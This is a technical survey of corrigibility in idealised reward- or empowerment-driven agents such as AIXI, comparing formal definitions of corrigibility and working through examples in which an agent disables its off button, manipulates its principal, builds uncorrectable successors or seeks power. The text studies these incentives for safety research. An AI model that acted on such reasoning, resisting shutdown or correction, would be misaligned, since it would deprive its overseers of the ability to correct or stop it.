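# Corrigibility of self-improving agents driven by reward or empowerment

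## Reward, self-improvement and correction: the basic notions

An artificial agent is corrigible if it accepts correction from its principal, the person or group with the authority to correct it. A corrigible agent does not prevent correction, provoke it or manipulate its principal, though researchers differ over the exact definition.

Corrigibility is harder to secure in an agent that improves itself, because every later version must also accept correction. The agent's drive, whether reward or empowerment, may add to the difficulty. Reward is a number that the agent receives at every step and tries to accumulate. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into its future observations, which makes it a rough measure of control. Much of the exact reasoning about both drives concerns ideal agents that nobody can build, above all AIXI, which Marcus Hutter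 introduced in 2000. In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) claim that an agent of this type maximises its empowerment in the course of maximising its reward. If they are right, ideal reward maximisation brings a pull towards control, which seems likely to make such an agent harder to correct.

### Action, observation, reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent picks an action from a finite list at each time step, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The environment is everything outside the agent, including the principal and any switch that cuts the power.

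The history, written $h_{<t}$, is the record of all actions, observations and rewards up to now. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the next action, or the probabilities of actions, for every possible history. Textbook versions of reinforcement learning usually assume that the agent needs only a compact description of the present. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) explains that the general version drops this assumption, so anything in the past may affect what happens next. Because a policy can depend on the whole history, it can behave impeccably for a thousand steps and differently on the next one.

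Since the loop never ends, the agent needs some way to compare endless streams of reward. The usual device is a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1: a reward that arrives $k$ steps from now counts for $\gamma^k$ of its size. The value of a policy is the expected sum of future rewards with later rewards discounted in this way:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k} r_{t+k}\right],$$

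where $\nu$ stands for the environment and the expectation runs over everything that policy and environment leave to chance. The action-value, or Q-value, answers a narrower question, namely how much the agent can expect if it takes one particular action now and follows the policy afterwards. It equals the expected reward of this step plus $\gamma$ times the value of where the agent then stands. An asterisk, as in $V^*$ or $Q^*$, marks the value under the best possible policy.

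Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards, while another gives nothing now and 1 at every later step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the Q-values are 1 and 9, so a value maximiser waits. With $\gamma = 0.4$ they are 1 and about 0.67, so it takes the immediate reward. At $\gamma = 0$ the agent is myopic, meaning that it considers only the reward at the present step. The mathematics does not determine the right $\gamma$, so the designer has to choose it, and that choice affects how much the agent has to lose from an interruption.

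*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) multiplies the discounted sum of rewards by $1-\gamma$, which keeps values between 0 and 1 when rewards lie in that range. Everitt and colleagues do not scale the sum, so their values can reach $1/(1-\gamma)$. The factor is the same for all actions, so it does not change any decision. The formulas below use the unscaled sum because it is easier to read.

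### AIXI

All of this presupposes an environment whose workings the agent knows. Hutter's idea, which he sets out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, was to take the equations for a known environment and to put a mixture of all computable environments in its place. An environment is computable if some program can generate its responses. The mixture $\xi$ gives each candidate $\nu$ a positive prior weight $w(\nu)$:

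$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}).$$

Here $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ is the probability that environment $\nu$ returns the observations and rewards $e_1,\dots,e_t$ if the agent takes the actions $a_1,\dots,a_t$. AIXI is the policy that takes the action of highest expected value under the mixture:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a Q^*_{\xi}(h_{<t}, a).$$

The weights favour simpler environments. Each extra bit in the shortest program that produces an environment halves its weight, so a 10-bit world starts out eight times as likely as a 13-bit one. AIXI then updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it makes observations. If each of the next three observations has a probability of one half in the simpler world but is certain in the more complex one, the two worlds become equally likely, and a fourth such observation makes the complex world more likely. AIXI has no separate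 drive to explore, and does so when it expects the knowledge to bring it more reward.

Hayashi and Takahashi also write AIXI's rule as a weighted average of the best Q-value in each environment, $\sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\,Q^*_\nu(h_{<t},a)$. The two formulas are not equivalent. Suppose an agent faces two doors, one leading to a reward of 1 per step forever and the other to nothing. Each door is equally likely to be the rewarding one, and the agent cannot go back after opening one. It can open a door blind, spend a step looking behind both, or spend a step idling. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the mixture formula gives these options values of 5, 9 and 8.1. The averaged formula gives idling a value of 9, the same as looking, because the best continuation in each separate environment already goes through the right door. This amounts to assuming that the agent's uncertainty will vanish after one step.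 The error has little effect on the paper, whose later equations use $Q^*_\xi$, but it leaves out the value of gathering information, which is a large part of what makes AIXI interesting.

AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent earns a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by the prior. In any single environment another agent may well do better, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues note in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report from Google DeepMind. AIXI does not always learn to behave optimally, even in environments to which its prior gives a positive weight, although Hayashi and Takahashi state that it does. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recalls a counterexample, the "dogmatic prior" that Jan Leike and Hutter constructed in 2015. This prior makes the agent nearly certain that the slightest departure from some fixed policy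 will bring zero reward forever, so the agent never departs from the policy and never learns otherwise. What AIXI would do about an off switch therefore depends on its prior as well as its reward. It can also depend on how ties are broken, because the definition permits either of two actions that share the highest value. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) notes that AIXI is therefore not unique.

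No computer can run AIXI, because its mixture contains infinitely many programs, no algorithm can compute the weights exactly, and its planning covers every possible future. Theorists still use it. Kim and Lee call it a useful theoretical model of powerful goal-driven AI. A LessWrong post about Hayashi and Takahashi's paper adds that general AI has no agreed definition, so an exact ideal is one of the few things one can prove theorems about. Genewein and colleagues compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which sets limits for every engine without specifying how to build one. Some algorithms approximate AIXI from below and improve with more computation, though the brute-force ones need impractical amounts of it.

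The idealisation limits how AIXI can model shutdown. AIXI considers only computable hypotheses but is itself uncomputable, so it cannot represent itself as a machine inside its environment. It can learn that rewards stop after somebody presses a button, but it cannot represent the possibility that the button stops AIXI itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the theory to agents that are part of the world they reason about, but most of the classical results are about agents outside it.

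### Learning, self-editing, successors

People use "self-improvement" for at least three different things, and an argument about one of them often fails for the others.

An agent can improve simply by learning. A chess program that loses to an opening and avoids it afterwards has become better, though nobody has rewritten it. Everitt and colleagues point out that standard learning algorithms do not modify their policy in the sense defined above. A policy already specifies how the agent will act after every history it might experience. Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them, improves by learning.

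Everitt and colleagues model self-editing by giving every action two parts, what the agent does to the world and which policy will choose its next action. An agent that always picks its current policy never edits itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own source code, provided that it has first proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility. An agent can also edit itself by accident, as when a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its computer, which changes its future policy. And an agent may edit its goal as well as its way of pursuing it. For instance, a chess-playing agent might find a bug in its text interface that lets it swap its utility function (the rule by which it scores outcomes) for one that returns the top score whatever happens. Everitt and colleagues assume that any edit is possible at any time. This deliberately overstates what real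 systems can do, so that a proof that an agent will not edit itself also covers agents with fewer opportunities to do so.

Self-improvement can also happen through successors. Genewein and colleagues use "recursive self-improvement" for AI that speeds up the research and development of further AI. The obvious routes are better code and chip designs, but Genewein and colleagues also include data that one generation produces and the next trains on, as the game-playing system AlphaZero did with its own games, and gains from dividing labour among many agents. They think weak loops of this kind, with humans still involved, are arguably running already, and that nobody understands the dynamics well enough to say how far such loops will go.

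In theory, an agent editing itself and an agent building a successor look similar, since both are choosing what acts next. The difference matters to a principal in practice because the old agent can keep running alongside its successor, and the off switch may be connected only to the old agent.

### What a principal can correct

Correction here means any change the principal makes to the agent's course of action. The bluntest form is shutdown, after which the agent's choices have no effect. An override replaces a single action and leaves the agent otherwise unchanged. The principal can also replace the policy, by retraining the agent or patching its code, so that a different rule picks the actions from the next step on.

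How a principal can change an agent's goal depends on where that goal is specified. AIXI receives its reward from outside, along with its observations. A principal who starts to reward different behaviour therefore changes AIXI's environment but not AIXI itself, which still maximises reward and adapts its behaviour accordingly. If the agent instead scores outcomes by a utility function in its own code, the principal has to replace that function. Everitt and colleagues refer to this case when they mention designers who specified the first utility function wrongly and want to try again. Their model covers only the edits that an agent makes to itself. For changes that come from outside, they cite earlier work by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring.

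These forms of correction differ widely in how they affect the agent's reward. An override may take away one step's reward or none, and a new policy might even increase the agent's reward.

### Information in bits

Empowerment needs one more piece of vocabulary, from information theory. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone sees it. For an outcome $X$ with probabilities $p(x)$ it is

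$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x),$$

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and three fair coins have 3. A coin with heads on both sides has none, since the flip tells nobody anything. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten comes to about 0.47 bits.

Mutual information measures how much of the uncertainty about one thing disappears once another is known. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, apply it to an agent's actions $A$ and what its sensors show later, $S$:

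$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A).$$

The last term is the uncertainty about $S$ that remains for someone who knows $A$. Suppose an agent sets three switches at random, and each switch controls one lamp. Eight patterns are equally likely, so the lamps have 3 bits of entropy. Anyone who knows the switch positions also knows the state of the lamps, so the last term is zero and the mutual information is 3 bits. If one lamp is disconnected and flickers at random, the lamps still have 3 bits of entropy, but 1 of those bits is unrelated to the switches, so the mutual information drops to 2 bits. Unreliable wiring also reduces it. A single lamp that obeys its switch nine times in ten carries only about 0.53 bits of information about the switch, instead of 1.

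The mutual information also depends on how the agent behaves. If it never touches the switches, its actions do not vary and the mutual information is zero, however good the wiring is. Empowerment removes this dependence by taking the highest mutual information over all possible ways of choosing actions, so it measures what the agent could do, even if the agent never does it.

### An agent with an off button

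A small example will serve for comparing the different drives and safeguards. An agent earns a reward of 1 at every step, and its discount factor is 0.9. If nobody interferes, its future is worth

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.9} = 10.$$

The agent's principal holds an off button. Once it is pressed, the agent can no longer act and every later reward is 0. The agent's future is therefore worth 0 if the principal presses the button before the next reward, 1 if the press comes after one more reward, and about 6.5 if it comes after ten more. An override that removes only the present reward lowers the value of the future from 10 to 9.

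Setting the reward to zero after a press is a modelling choice, and it matters because zero is the worst possible reward on a scale from 0 to 1 but the best on a scale from −1 to 0. The 10 measures the reward the agent receives, which may be unrelated to how much good the agent does. A principal who reaches for the button presumably thinks the agent is doing too little good.

Hayashi and Takahashi raise a problem of this kind at the end of their paper. They write that an unmoderated drive for control may conflict with human interests, even in an AI scientist that wants only to find the truth, and that designers will need mechanisms such as safe exploration or "alignment constraints" to keep the agent's influence beneficial. They do not say what the constraints would be. Their mathematics includes no principal or button, they report no experiments, and they assume unlimited computation and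 an environment that the agent's prior already includes. Hayashi (2025) is blunter in *20250529_AGI開発のジレンマ* ("The dilemma of AGI development"), a set of slides from May of that year. He argues that the road to general AI requires ever more autonomous agents, and that more autonomy tends to make an agent stop following its user's instructions. He gives mathematics for the link between Self-AIXI and empowerment, but only asserts the step from autonomy to disobedience. It remains open whether that step holds, and which constraint, if any, would make an agent with 10 to lose leave the button to its principal and would still bind whatever the agent turns itself into.

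## What it means for an agent to be corrigible

An agent can leave its off button under the principal's control and still behave in ways that no principal would accept. It might hide every sign of trouble, so that the principal never sees a reason to press the button. It might start a copy of itself on another machine before letting the principal switch it off. Researchers wrote their definitions of corrigibility largely to rule out such behavior, but the definitions do not all rule out the same things, so an agent can be corrigible under one definition and not under another.

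### The desiderata of 2015

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives two lists of requirements, and the informal one has four items. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the damage. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new subsystems, so any agents it creates must also be corrigible.

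The formal list belongs to a small model of shutdown. The agent takes an action $a_1$, makes an observation $o$ and then takes a second action $a_2$. Some observations tell it that the programmers have pressed the button, and some second actions amount to shutting down. The programmers already have a utility function $U_N$ for normal operation, which they do not fully trust. They want a function $U(a_1,o,a_2)$ with at least five properties:

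1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down if the programmers press the button.
2. It gives no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It gives no incentive to press the button or to cause a press in some other way.
4. It gives an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises $U_N$.

Without the fifth property, an agent that never did anything would qualify as corrigible. The second and third properties conflict. The agent with an off button would lose 10 if the button were pressed immediately, so it has a reason to prevent that. If the principal instead gave it 12 for being switched off, it would have a reason to get the button pressed, and Soares and colleagues point out that it might do deliberate harm to make that happen.

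In this model, pressing the button only informs the agent, which then has to shut itself down. A button that cuts the power ensures the first property whatever the agent's goals are, as long as the button still works and nothing else is running on the agent's behalf.

Soares and colleagues phrase the formal list in terms of incentives because they reject any design in which the agent has an incentive to resist but is unable to. Suppose the designers add a penalty for deception to the utility function of an agent that still gains from misleading them. The agent then has a reason to search for ways of influencing them that the penalty does not cover. Soares and colleagues argue that code that runs such a search is dangerous even if the search fails. They compare the penalty to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. They admit that they know of no utility function that meets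 all five requirements.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a version of corrigibility by what happens rather than by the agent's incentives. In their model, the agent makes a first decision, the human either requests shutdown ($H=0$) or does not, the agent makes a second decision, and the system either shuts down ($S=0$) or does not. $S=0$ requires that any subagents have stopped as well. The outcome has utility $U$ for the human, where 0 is neutral. Their running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It could steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or open a new chat window when the user does ask.

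A policy $\pi$ is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions. The first is obedience:

$$P^{\pi}(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1.$$

The "do" means that the modeller sets the request by hand. The agent must therefore shut down even after requests that this human would never make.

The second condition is that the agent ensures the human's vigilance. A vigilant human requests shutdown whenever it is the better option on the information available:

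$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}^H] < \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0} \mid \mathrm{pa}^H] \;\Rightarrow\; H=0.$$

Here $\mathrm{pa}^H$ is what the human knows when deciding, and $U_{S=0}$ is the utility if the system shuts down. A human who always requests shutdown is also vigilant, but is of little use as a supervisor.

The third condition, caution, is $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] \ge 0$, so shutting the agent down must not leave the human below the neutral level. It is meant to stop an agent from making itself indispensable. Suppose an agent has taken over an electricity grid, so that leaving it running is worth −5 to the human and switching it off is worth −20. A vigilant human leaves it running, and so never gives a shutdown instruction that the agent could disobey. The agent therefore satisfies vigilance and obedience, and only caution rules it out, because −20 is below 0.

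Carey and Everitt prove from the three conditions that the human does not lose by having the agent. When continuing is worse than shutdown, the vigilant human requests shutdown and the obedient agent complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as shutdown. The expected utility is therefore at least that of shutdown, which is zero or more by the caution condition.

The definition still leaves room for some manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and if the net effect is positive, a vigilant human has no reason to stop it. The definition also applies to an agent together with a particular human, so an agent that meets it with an attentive principal can fail it with a distracted one. Perhaps the most serious difficulty is that vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt concede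 that a designer who knew this function could simply build an agent to maximise it. Their definition is more useful as a target for approximate methods than as something to compute.

### When the principal changes their mind

A principal's goals may also change. Alex Turner proposed in 2020 that people really want "non-obstruction" from corrigibility, meaning that for every goal in some broad set, switching the agent on should leave the principal no worse off than leaving it off. Carey and Everitt turn this into a condition on their model by requiring that the agent still do at least as well for the human as shutdown would when they change the human's utility function and corresponding behaviour.

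An odd version of the chatbot shows why this is stricter than being helpful. It manipulates the user, works out what the user values, and then does the opposite of what the user asks. This makes it shut down exactly when it should, so it benefits the user while disobeying every instruction. If the user instead cares only about being obeyed, the chatbot's expected utility drops to −1, compared with 0 for shutdown, and it becomes an obstruction.

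Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every such change that leaves the human's vigilance intact. The theorem does not include caution, because they compare against shutting down the agent after it has already acted. The agent that runs the grid can therefore pass, though it would fail Turner's original test, which compares against a world in which nobody ever switched the agent on.

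### Hudson's test of a goal

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, defines corrigibility as a property of goals. A goal $G=(R,\gamma)$ consists of a reward function and a discount factor. The state of the world includes the agent's current goal, so changing the goal changes the state. Shutdown also counts as a change of goal, in effect to one that has the agent do nothing.

The definition compares two worlds. In the actual world, with transition probabilities $P$, updates sent through designated channels can replace the agent's goal. The altered world $P_C$ is the same except that, in some chosen set of states, the goal persists through those updates. Write $A^*_G(s;P)$ for the set of actions that are optimal for $G$ in state $s$. The goal is corrigible if

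$$A^*_G(s;P) = A^*_G(s;P_C)$$

for every state in which the agent has that goal and for every choice of the set. In words, a guarantee that the goal will survive requested updates never changes what the agent should do. The restriction to designated channels matters, since an agent with a corrigible goal may still resist a stranger who tries to rewrite it.

The off-button agent fails this test. Suppose the principal will press the button right after the next reward unless the agent uses the current step to disable it. The agent earns no reward during that step. Leaving the button alone is worth 1 and disabling it is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, so the agent disables it. If its goal were guaranteed to survive the press, leaving the button alone would be worth 10 and disabling it would still be worth 9. The guarantee changes the best action, so the goal is not corrigible. With a discount factor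 of zero, leaving the button alone is worth 1 and disabling it is worth 0, with or without the guarantee, so the agent leaves it alone.

The test detects only resistance that serves to preserve the goal. A myopic agent that receives a reward of 5 for smashing the button and 1 for working will smash the button whether or not a press would change its goal, so its goal counts as corrigible under the definition. The test also covers only updates that take effect after an action is finished. Hudson calls a corrigible goal "interruptible" if the chance of an update cutting an action short never changes the optimal choice. This matters if the principal wants to stop something dangerous halfway through.

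### Successors of successors

A definition of corrigibility is of little use for a self-improving agent if it covers only the first version. The formal list of 2015 requires successors to obey shutdown commands. Read literally, this covers only one generation of successors, because a successor could obey while building a third agent that does not. The informal list avoids this gap by requiring new agents to be corrigible, since a corrigible agent builds only corrigible agents.

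Hudson calls a goal recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and every agent that it gives an incentive to create also has a recursively corrigible goal. Applying this definition requires knowing which actions create agents without such goals. Hudson assumes that a list of these actions is given, and suggests that "training a neural network on an incorrigible goal" might serve as a rough version of it in the short term. But a self-improving agent is likely to find unlisted ways of making successors.

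*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) treats the same problem over a fixed number of rounds. The state of the world includes a description of every running subagent, and each new subagent must meet the conditions of corrigibility in all later rounds. The chain of requirements ends with the last round. Nayebi also adds a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much control the humans have lost. No action may raise the expected value of this number above what it would be if the agent did nothing. This rule covers an agent that never touches the switch but makes oversight a little harder with each step.

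### Requests and circumstances

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, goes the other way and asks for less. He is interested only in whether people could stop a malfunctioning agent, so he leaves out deception, repair and successors. His agent must do three things:

1. Shut down in circumstances $C$ when somebody requests it.
2. Not try to prevent shutdown requests in circumstances $C$.
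3. Otherwise pursue its goals competently.

Thorstad replaces the button with a request because people can ask for shutdown in other ways, and includes the circumstances because the right response may differ from case to case. Thorstad also drops the ban on agents causing their own shutdown, which the philosopher Elliott Thornley had kept in an otherwise similar list. If an agent's next action would lead to catastrophe, Thorstad sees no reason to assume that the agent should not encourage people to stop it.

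How much this demands depends on $C$. Thorstad is mainly concerned with the case where $C$ covers only situations in which the agent's actions would lead to existential catastrophe. An agent could then refuse every request to stop a spreadsheet calculation and still meet this standard. The standard may be right for judging arguments about extinction, but it is far too weak for someone who wants to retrain an agent.

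### Acts, incentives and dispositions

These definitions differ partly in whether they describe behaviour or incentives. Shutdown instructability and non-obstruction concern behaviour and its results. Carey and Everitt see this as an advantage because a tester does not need to see the agent's internals or assume that it maximises anything. The formal 2015 list and Hudson's test concern incentives. Thorstad's definition combines the two, since shutting down is an act and trying to prevent a request is an intention.

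The difference matters in practice. An agent that would resist correction can behave perfectly if it is confined securely enough, even though its incentives are wrong. An agent with no reason to resist may still accidentally cut the wire to its off switch while digging for something else. Hudson mentions that corrigible goals do not remove the danger of such side effects.

In a 2017 essay, Paul Christiano used "corrigible" more broadly, to describe an agent disposed to help its user stay informed and in control. Such an agent points out its own mistakes without being asked. Max Harms later proposed a similar definition, based on how far the agent empowers its principal. A disposition is harder to test than an act and harder to write down than an incentive, but it may cover situations that nobody thought to list.

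The table applies the more exact definitions to four awkward cases. It leaves out Christiano's because his definition depends on what an agent is trying to do, and the column headings describe only what the agent does.

| Definition | Obeys but manipulates its principal | Permits shutdown but builds a successor that does not | Provokes its own shutdown | Beneficial but unresponsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
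| Desiderata of Soares and colleagues, both lists | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Shutdown instructability (Carey and Everitt) | Fails if the principal then misses a needed shutdown | Fails obedience | Passes unless the provocation leaves the human below neutral | Fails obedience |
| Non-obstruction, in the version of Carey and Everitt | Fails if the principal then misses a needed shutdown | Fails | Passes | Fails |
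| Corrigible goal (Hudson) | Fails if it manipulates to keep its goal | Can pass, but is not recursively corrigible | Depends on the motive | Fails if it refuses updates to keep its goal |
| Shutdown requests (Thorstad) | Fails if it manipulates to prevent requests | Passes | Passes | Fails in general, passes if $C$ covers only catastrophe |

The definitions disagree most about an agent that provokes its own shutdown. Under Hudson's test, the result depends on why the agent seeks the new goal. If it expects the new goal to produce better results by the standard of its present one, then guaranteeing that the present goal will persist removes its reason to seek the change. Its best action changes, so it fails. An agent rewarded for the request itself passes, because the guarantee doesn't affect its best action. An unresponsive agent can also pass. If its update channel is disconnected, no update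 can ever take effect, so the two worlds in Hudson's test are identical and the agent passes whatever its goal.

Only the 2015 desiderata exclude all four agents, and only when the formal and informal lists are combined. The formal list does not cover manipulation unrelated to the button, and the informal list does not mention shutdown that the agent itself provokes. The second column seems the most important for a self-improving agent, and in that column Thorstad's definition and Hudson's basic one are too weak on their own.

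### Corrigible and harmful, helpful and incorrigible

The agent in the last column of the table does good but fails most of the definitions. Nayebi proves, in a game with a single round, that neither being corrigible nor benefiting the human implies the other. The assistant can act at once, which disables the off switch; wait for the human, who replies "on" or "off"; or switch itself off. The human receives $u_a$ if the action goes ahead and $u_o$ if it does not.

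Nayebi's example of corrigibility without benefit sets $u_a=-2$ and $u_o=-1$, and has the human always reply "on". The corrigible assistant tells the truth, waits for the reply and carries out the action, which leaves the human with −2.

An assistant can benefit the human without being corrigible. Suppose $u_a$ is a small positive number, such as 0.5, and $u_o=0$. An assistant that acts immediately, without telling the human, gives the human 0.5 for certain, but it also disables the switch and leaves the human no chance to object.

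This is consistent with Carey and Everitt's result that their version of corrigibility guarantees benefit, because Nayebi's harmful example breaks both of the conditions they add to obedience. The human is not vigilant, since "off" would have been the better reply, and the situation does not satisfy caution, since even shutdown leaves the human at −1. Vigilance alone would only halve the loss. When Nayebi also assumes vigilance and caution, he derives benefit for an assistant built on his scheme of ranked utilities. They disagree about whether to include the human's good judgement in the definition of corrigibility or list it as a separate assumption.

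Listing it separately seems clearer, at least for a principal who wants to know what the agent itself contributes. The harmful example also somewhat supports Thorstad's decision to drop the ban on self-shutdown, because an assistant that switched itself off would have left the human with −1 instead of −2. The 2015 desiderata forbid an incentive to do that.

### An agent missing from its own model

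The behavioural definitions are the easiest of these to apply to AIXI. A modeller can describe AIXI, its principal and the switch from outside and check what happens after a request, regardless of what AIXI believes about itself. Carey and Everitt's model covers a single request, but they suggest treating each moment of a longer interaction as a separate shutdown problem, with all earlier decisions counted together as that problem's first decision.

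The 2015 desiderata fit AIXI less well. AIXI can observe that somebody has pressed a button, and shutting down can be one of its actions. But the desiderata describe a utility function over actions and observations, while AIXI receives its reward from outside, so the designers would have to build the five properties into whatever produces the reward. If pressing the button cuts the power, AIXI can't take a second action.

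A change of goal is the hardest case. AIXI's own rule for choosing actions is not in any of the environments that it considers, so if a technician plans to replace this rule with one that minimises reward, AIXI cannot represent the plan as a change to itself. When it computes $Q^*_{\xi}$, it assumes that it will choose every later action by its present rule. Hudson's comparison between a goal that persists and one that does not therefore cannot be applied here. One could say that AIXI passes this test, but only in the way that an agent with a dead update channel does.

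AIXI therefore treats different kinds of correction differently. It can learn to expect an override that takes effect after it has issued its action, just as it can learn to expect a loss of reward after a press, and it may have a reason to avoid both. But if a technician temporarily changes its policy and the history records the altered agent's poor actions, AIXI will later attribute the poor rewards to those actions and expect to choose better ones next time. It would not learn to avoid the technician from this alone. Such an agent might let a technician rewrite it but resist losing power, and neither response would come from a preference for or against correction.

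To fix this, Hudson makes the goal part of the state. The agent can then predict that it will pursue the new goal after an update, and judge the result by its current one. This is circular, because a reward function takes states as input and each state now contains a reward function. Hudson therefore has to restrict which reward functions the model allows. The agent must also be able to observe its own goal.

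To foresee the effects of an update, AIXI would also have to predict an ideal maximiser of the new goal, which is as uncomputable as AIXI itself and so lies outside AIXI's hypotheses. Hudson's definition therefore suits approximations of AIXI better than AIXI itself. Self-AIXI fits the definition slightly better than AIXI because it predicts its own future actions with the mixture policy $\zeta$, and those predictions can include a change in its behaviour. However, its model still does not include its goal.

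## Why a reward maximiser may resist shutdown

An agent need not have anything against correction to fail these definitions. It may simply be pursuing something that a working off switch puts at risk. For a reward maximiser, the argument has four premises:

1. The agent takes the actions with the highest expected future reward.
2. Shutdown ends that reward, or leaves less of it than the agent would otherwise get.
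3. The agent can make shutdown less likely.
4. Doing so costs the agent less reward than it saves.

An agent that meets all four conditions will resist shutdown. The incentive is instrumental, meaning that the agent resists only because doing so serves another goal. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 made the informal version of this argument well known, claiming that staying in operation helps with almost any goal.

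### What resistance is worth

The agent with an off button earns 1 at every step and has a discount factor of 0.9, so its future is worth 10 if nobody interferes. Suppose the principal will press the button right after the next reward with probability 0.2, and otherwise will never press it. As before, disabling the button costs the agent the present step's reward. Its two options are worth

$$\text{leave alone: } 1 + 0.8 \times 9 = 8.2, \qquad \text{disable: } 0 + 9 = 9,$$

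so it disables the button.

Whether the agent disables the button depends on the risk of a press and on how patient the agent is. If there is a single risk of a press and its probability is below 1/9, the agent does better to leave the button alone. If the same risk returns at every step, leaving the button alone at a risk of 0.2 is worth only about 3.6, and any risk above roughly 1.2 per cent per step makes disabling worthwhile. With a discount factor of 0.8 and a single risk of 0.2, leaving the button alone is worth 4.2 and disabling it 4, so the agent leaves it alone.

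Whether the agent resists also depends on the kind of correction. Suppose the principal is certain to override the agent's next action, and the agent loses only that step's reward. Accepting the override is worth $1 + 0 + 8.1 = 9.1$, while using the present step to prevent it is worth 9. The same agent that disables its off button therefore accepts the override.

If we now subtract 2 from every reward that the agent receives while it is running, it prefers to be shut down. A step of work brings −1, a step spent on the button brings −2, and a shutdown still brings 0. The subtraction would not change the choices of an agent that always runs forever, because every policy would lose the same 20. Here, leaving the button alone is worth $-1 + 0.8 \times (-9) = -8.2$ and disabling it is worth −11. If the agent can press the button itself, that is its best option, because it gets −2 for that step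 and 0 afterwards.

### Missing probability as death

The modeller chose the zero after a press in the example, but in AIXI's case it follows from the mathematics. Some of the programs in AIXI's mixture run forever without producing another observation, and no algorithm can identify and remove them all. The probabilities that AIXI gives to all possible next observations can therefore add up to less than 1. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies. If the probabilities add up to 0.8, AIXI assigns probability 0.2 to dying at this step. An agent that receives no observation can take no further action, because its policy has nothing to respond to. AIXI can therefore assign a probability to the end of its experience, even though it cannot model itself as a machine that somebody switches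 off.

Martin and colleagues prove that replacing the missing probability with the probability of moving to a permanent state with zero reward does not change any policy's value. They also prove two theorems about a version of AIXI that knows its true environment. If its rewards are never negative, it avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death, provided that some other action has positive value. If all its rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Both results follow because death has a value of 0, while some alternative has a higher value in the first case and every alternative has a lower value in the second. If rewards can be positive or negative, the choice depends on whether the agent expects their total to be above or below zero.

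Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers could exploit this dependence on the sign of the rewards. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself further. The designers would not have to specify a forbidden condition that a clever agent might get around. Martin and colleagues concede that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that it would be hard to give it a fairly safe way to destroy itself. Such an agent would also violate the 2015 desiderata.

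Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death goes to zero along the path it actually takes, whatever the true risk. Suppose AIXI is equally unsure between a world that kills it with probability 0.1 at every step and an otherwise identical world that never does. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous world by 0.9, and it cannot learn from its own death, the only event that would count strongly for that world. After 44 steps it is about 99 per cent sure that it is safe, even if it is in the dangerous world, where only about one agent in a hundred lives that long.

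The theorem does not cover actions that AIXI avoids. If jumping off a cliff is fatal and AIXI never jumps, it may go on believing that a jump would kill it. The same reasoning seems to apply to an off button. As AIXI worked next to a working button, it would see less and less reason to disable it, although the danger would be unchanged. But if AIXI disabled the button on its first day, it would never collect that evidence and could remain convinced that a working button is deadly.

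### How many reward functions favour staying on

The discussion so far has assumed that the rewards are given. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) examine which actions are optimal across many reward functions. They consider environments with a finite number of states, in which the agent always knows its current state and each state has a fixed reward. They assign the same set of rewards to the states in every possible way and count the assignments that make a given action optimal.

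Suppose an agent has to choose between switching itself off for good and entering a workshop with three places where it can stay forever. Four different rewards can be assigned to the off state and the three places in 24 ways. If the agent maximises only its long-run average reward, it switches off in the 6 cases where the off state has the highest reward and enters the workshop in the other 18. These counts don't depend on whether the rewards are positive, because the off state also receives one of the four rewards.

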